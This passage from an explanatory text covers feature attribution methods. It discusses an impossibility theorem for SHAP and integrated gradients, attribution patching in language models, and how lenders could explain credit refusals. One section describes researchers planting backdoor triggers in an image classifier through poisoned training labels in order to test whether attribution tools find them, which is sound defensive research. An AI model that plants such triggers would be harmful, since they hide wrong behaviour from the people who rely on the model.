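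Pre-softmax derivatives often highlight the object in an image, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the scores also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like, and that the derivatives reflect this model. To test this, they trained one network to make its implicit model more realistic and another to make it less realistic. They then replaced the pixels that each network's derivatives ranked lowest with the image's average value and measured the remaining accuracy.

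The derivatives from the more realistic network were better at finding dispensable pixels, even for an ordinary network, where they did better than that network's own derivatives. This supports the explanation, but replacing many pixels at once is a large change, and a network's own derivatives are not guaranteed to predict its response. The result also means that a map can do well on such a test by showing where objects usually are, without showing anything specific to the network. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using pre-softmax derivatives to interpret classifiers.

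### An impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients and SHAP were meant to improve on the derivative by taking larger changes into account. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that these methods can be no better than guessing for predicting how a model responds to inputs near a given case.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

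There are also two assumptions about the setting. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes the analyst cares about, as a black image usually does. The set of possible models must be varied enough to include models that behave in any way of interest within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks meet this condition.

Suppose that an analyst wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near a case, for example whether the output rises or falls with income. The analyst may use any rule that turns the attribution into an answer. Bilodeau and colleagues measure the rule by how often it is right for the least favourable model of each kind:

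worst-case success on rising models + worst-case success on falling models ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves a total of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, as does always answering "rising" (1 + 0). No rule that uses only the attribution can achieve a higher total.

The idea of the proof is that a model can have any behaviour near the case together with any attribution. With a single feature, completeness leaves only one possible attribution, the output at the case minus the output at the baseline. It depends on two points and doesn't reflect the slope at either. For example, suppose that an applicant's income is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the baseline is 0. The table shows four models, each made of straight lines between the incomes listed:

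| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | Attribution to income | Effect of raising income to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.20 | +0.04 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.44 | −0.20 | +0.04 |

Income has the same attribution in models A, B and C, but a higher income helps in A, hurts in B and makes no difference in C. Models A and D respond identically to any change in income between 0.3 and 0.6, but their attributions to income have opposite signs. Linearity extends the argument to several features, because the proof can add functions of the other features to the model without changing the attribution to income.

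The theorem shows that a user can't reliably infer a model's local behaviour from SHAP or integrated gradients, which both satisfy its requirements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* instead describes it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) is closer to that description. It gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the earlier example of two identical columns, the models 4c₁ and 4c₂ make the same predictions, but a faithful ranking puts c₁ first for one and c₂ first for the other. A ranking that stays the same for both models must either be unfaithful to one of them or leave the two columns unranked.

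### How often attributions mislead in practice

Because a worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often a typical model would mislead an analyst, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied simple curves such as ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with a baseline split equally between −0.8 and 0.8, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for about 31% of the curves.

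This error rate depends heavily on the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues state that it lies between 25% and 50% for any baseline whose squared values average between 0.5 and 1. But with the single baseline 0.8, which meets that condition, the signs differ for only about 2% of the curves. The stated range does hold if the baseline values average zero.

They also tested trained networks on five tabular data sets and three image data sets. For each data set, they trained ten networks and took 20 test cases. They moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and recorded whether the average output was higher when the feature was above or below its current value. They then checked whether the feature's attribution predicted this result, and whether the size of the attribution predicted which features had an unusually large effect.

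SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to the level of guessing in almost every experiment. The derivative, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

Part of the poor result may come from how the experiment used the attributions. A higher attribution counted as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. But in a linear model with the average as the baseline, a feature with a positive weight and a below-average value has a negative attribution, although raising it would raise the output. The rule would then be wrong in about half the cases, even for a model this simple. An analyst could fix this by dividing the attribution by the difference between the feature's value and the baseline, which gives the weight. Integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum, which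 fits this explanation because no value can be below the minimum. The theorem applies to every way of reading the attribution, so this division helps only when the model is close to linear.

### What escapes the theorem

The theorem doesn't apply to models that are known to be simple. In a linear model, any of these attributions reveals the weight. A lender could also use only models in which a higher income never lowers the estimate, and would then know the direction of income's effect without computing an attribution.

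The impossibility result also doesn't apply to the derivative, because the derivative isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes to a feature, the derivative perfectly distinguishes models that respond to the feature from models that barely do.

For larger changes, they recommend running the model on changed inputs. Suppose that the output can't change by more than L per unit of the feature, and that an analyst wants to know whether it changes by at least ε anywhere within a distance δ. If the analyst tries n random values in that range, the chance of detecting such a change is

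1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

The formula works because the output's slope is limited, so the output cannot rise by ε and fall back within an arbitrarily narrow range of inputs. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs have a 92% chance of detecting the change and never produce a false alarm.

This works well for one feature, but the number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, with the same settings, a 90% chance of detection for ten features takes about 20,000 runs. That is feasible for many models, but an image has thousands of pixels, so the analyst has to decide beforehand which changes to try.

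### Finding planted triggers

Attributions could still help an analyst choose what to try. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by planting faults in an image classifier. They added a small picture to one training image in 3,000 and changed the label, so the network learned to give a wrong answer when the picture appeared. For example, adding a smiley face made it classify 96% of images as a bullfrog. Accuracy on normal images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

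The researchers planted 12 triggers, including pasted pictures, artistic styles and everyday objects. For the pasted pictures, they applied 16 attribution methods to images containing the trigger and measured how closely each map matched the trigger's location. Most methods did little or no better than an edge detector.

This test was easy in one respect, because the researchers supplied images with the trigger. An analyst without such images can't find the trigger from attributions. For example, one of the planted faults made the network classify some images containing a fork as a cicada, which an analyst couldn't predict from attributions for images without a fork.

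The test was strict in another respect, because a map scored well only if it matched the whole area of the pasted picture, about 8% of the image. A map that highlighted just the smiley's eyes would have scored poorly, even though an analyst could have used it to decide where to look. The analyst could then have covered the eyes and run the network again to see whether they mattered.

Casper and colleagues got more useful results from methods that construct an input to produce a chosen output, because the analyst doesn't need to have seen the trigger. These methods still had much room for improvement.

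Another approach is to look for the fault in the training data. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) start from one prediction and find the training images that most influenced it. They then take derivatives with respect to the pixels of those images to find which regions influenced the prediction. They report that this revealed shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary attribution failed to expose. The method shows where the network learned an association, which a map of the test image can't do, but the analyst still needs a test image on which the fault appears.

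### Estimating effects inside language models

Researchers who study language models often want to know how the output would change if they changed the value of an internal feature, such as a neuron or an attention head (a unit that carries information between words). Unlike most users of attributions, they specify the change in advance, so they can measure how accurate their estimates are.

They start with two prompts that differ in one respect, for example with two people's names swapped. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt but give a single internal feature the value it had on the other, and record how much the output changes. This measures the effect exactly but takes a separate run for every internal feature. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates it instead:

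estimated effect = derivative of the output with respect to the internal feature × change in the internal feature

An attention head outputs many numbers, so the researchers add up this product over all of them. A single backward pass gives the derivatives for every internal feature. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky used the same kind of approximation to estimate the effect of switching a unit off.

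Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with the measured effects for 14 combinations of model and task. They took the five internal features with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. It varied from 7% to 69%, with a median of 29%. The table shows some of the results, along with two corrections:

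| Model and task | Attribution patching | With curvature correction | With correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B), comparing numbers | 7.4% | 0.6% | – |
| GPT-2, identifying a person | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), identifying a person | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia (410M), identifying a person | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
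| Pythia (410M), recalling facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The curvature correction adds half the second derivative times the square of the change to the derivative's estimate. In the small model, lowering *a* from 1 to 0 causes a true fall of 0.684. The derivative alone gives an estimate of 0.181, and adding the correction gives 0.508. Dividing the change into five steps and correcting each one gives 0.696. Large changes need these steps because a single correction can overshoot, as it did for Pythia on the task of identifying a person.

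Zhang and Wang also treat an estimate as suspect if the ratio of the correction to the original estimate exceeds 0.3. In the small model the ratio is 1.8. On Pythia, this rule flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that inaccurate. The rule is meant to select estimates for checking, so false alarms only add some computation.

These errors can affect which internal features researchers study. One attention head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on the task of identifying a person, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Researchers who examined only the top 20 would have missed it. The correction moved it up to 12th.

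Much of the error arises in the layers that process the internal feature's output. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times that of the individual unit, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. An earlier paper, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), ruled out layer normalisation, an operation that rescales a network's internal values, as a cause. Removing it from GPT-2 did not improve the accuracy of attribution patching.

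A method's accuracy on one model also doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applied attribution patching to two models that control robots. The correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is not significantly different from zero. Detecting this difference required measuring some effects to compare with the estimates.

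A few exact measurements can also improve the remaining estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observed that many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They measured a small sample of effects exactly and added the median error to all the unchecked estimates. They used the remaining computing time to measure the internal features with the largest estimates. On the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same total computing time to measure only the features with the largest estimates.

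Carrying corrections over from earlier prompts was less reliable. For average effects over many prompts, it reduced the error by 75% to 79% when the task was to recall facts, but increased it by 52% when one of the models, Qwen2.5, had to identify a person. Even an exact measurement only describes the effect of changing one internal feature, so it doesn't predict what happens when several change together.

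### What a lender could tell a refused applicant

US lenders, like those covered by the European rules described earlier, may have to turn scores like these into reasons for refusing credit. In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to give refused applicants a right to specific reasons.

Take again the lender that uses the small model to estimate whether applicants will repay, and suppose that it approves anyone with an estimate of at least 0.5. It therefore refuses the applicant at (0, 1), whose estimate is 0.269. Each score supports a different true statement:

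| Score | *a* | *b* | What the lender could truthfully say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative at (0, 1) | 0.786 | 0.197 | "A slightly higher *a* would raise your estimate." |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0.150 | "Your *b* is why your estimate is higher than that of someone with 0 on both." |
| Shapley values, baseline (1, 1) | −0.684 | 0 | "Your *a* is why your estimate is lower than that of someone with 1 on both." |
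| Shapley values, average over applicants | −0.411 | 0.086 | "Compared with our average estimate, *a* lowered yours and *b* raised it." |
| Permutation importance | 0.109 | 0.0062 | "Across all applicants, our accuracy depends much more on *a* than on *b*." |

The last two rows assume, as before, that *a* and *b* are independent and evenly spread among applicants.

The applicant cannot learn from any of these statements what would have led to approval, but the lender can find out by running the model with other values of *a*. The estimate reaches 0.5 at *a* = 0.25, so the lender could say, "If your *a* had been 0.25 and nothing else had changed, we would have approved the loan."

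Estimating the required change from the derivative could mislead the applicant. At (0, 1), extending the slope in a straight line gives a required *a* of 0.29, which is a modest error. For an applicant at (0, 0), whose estimate is 0.119, the slope is only 0.42 and the same calculation gives 0.91, although the true requirement is 0.5. An applicant who believed the higher figure might give up on a loan they could get.

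With baseline (0, 0), *a* has an attribution of zero, so a lender might wrongly tell the applicant that *a* played no part in the refusal. With the average as the baseline, the applicant could correctly infer from the negative attribution for *a* that raising it would help, but only because this model's output always rises with *a*. In a more flexible model, like model B in the earlier table, acting on the same inference could lower the applicant's estimate.

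Rerunning the model shows only how it responds to the values the lender enters. If *a* is income, an applicant who takes a better-paid job may also have spent less time with their current employer, and a model that used both features could give a different result from the one the lender calculated. There may also be several ways to reach the cutoff. An applicant at (0, 0) would qualify with *a* at 0.5, or with *a* at 0.25 and *b* at 1. Which is easier depends on the applicant's circumstances, so the lender would do better to mention both.
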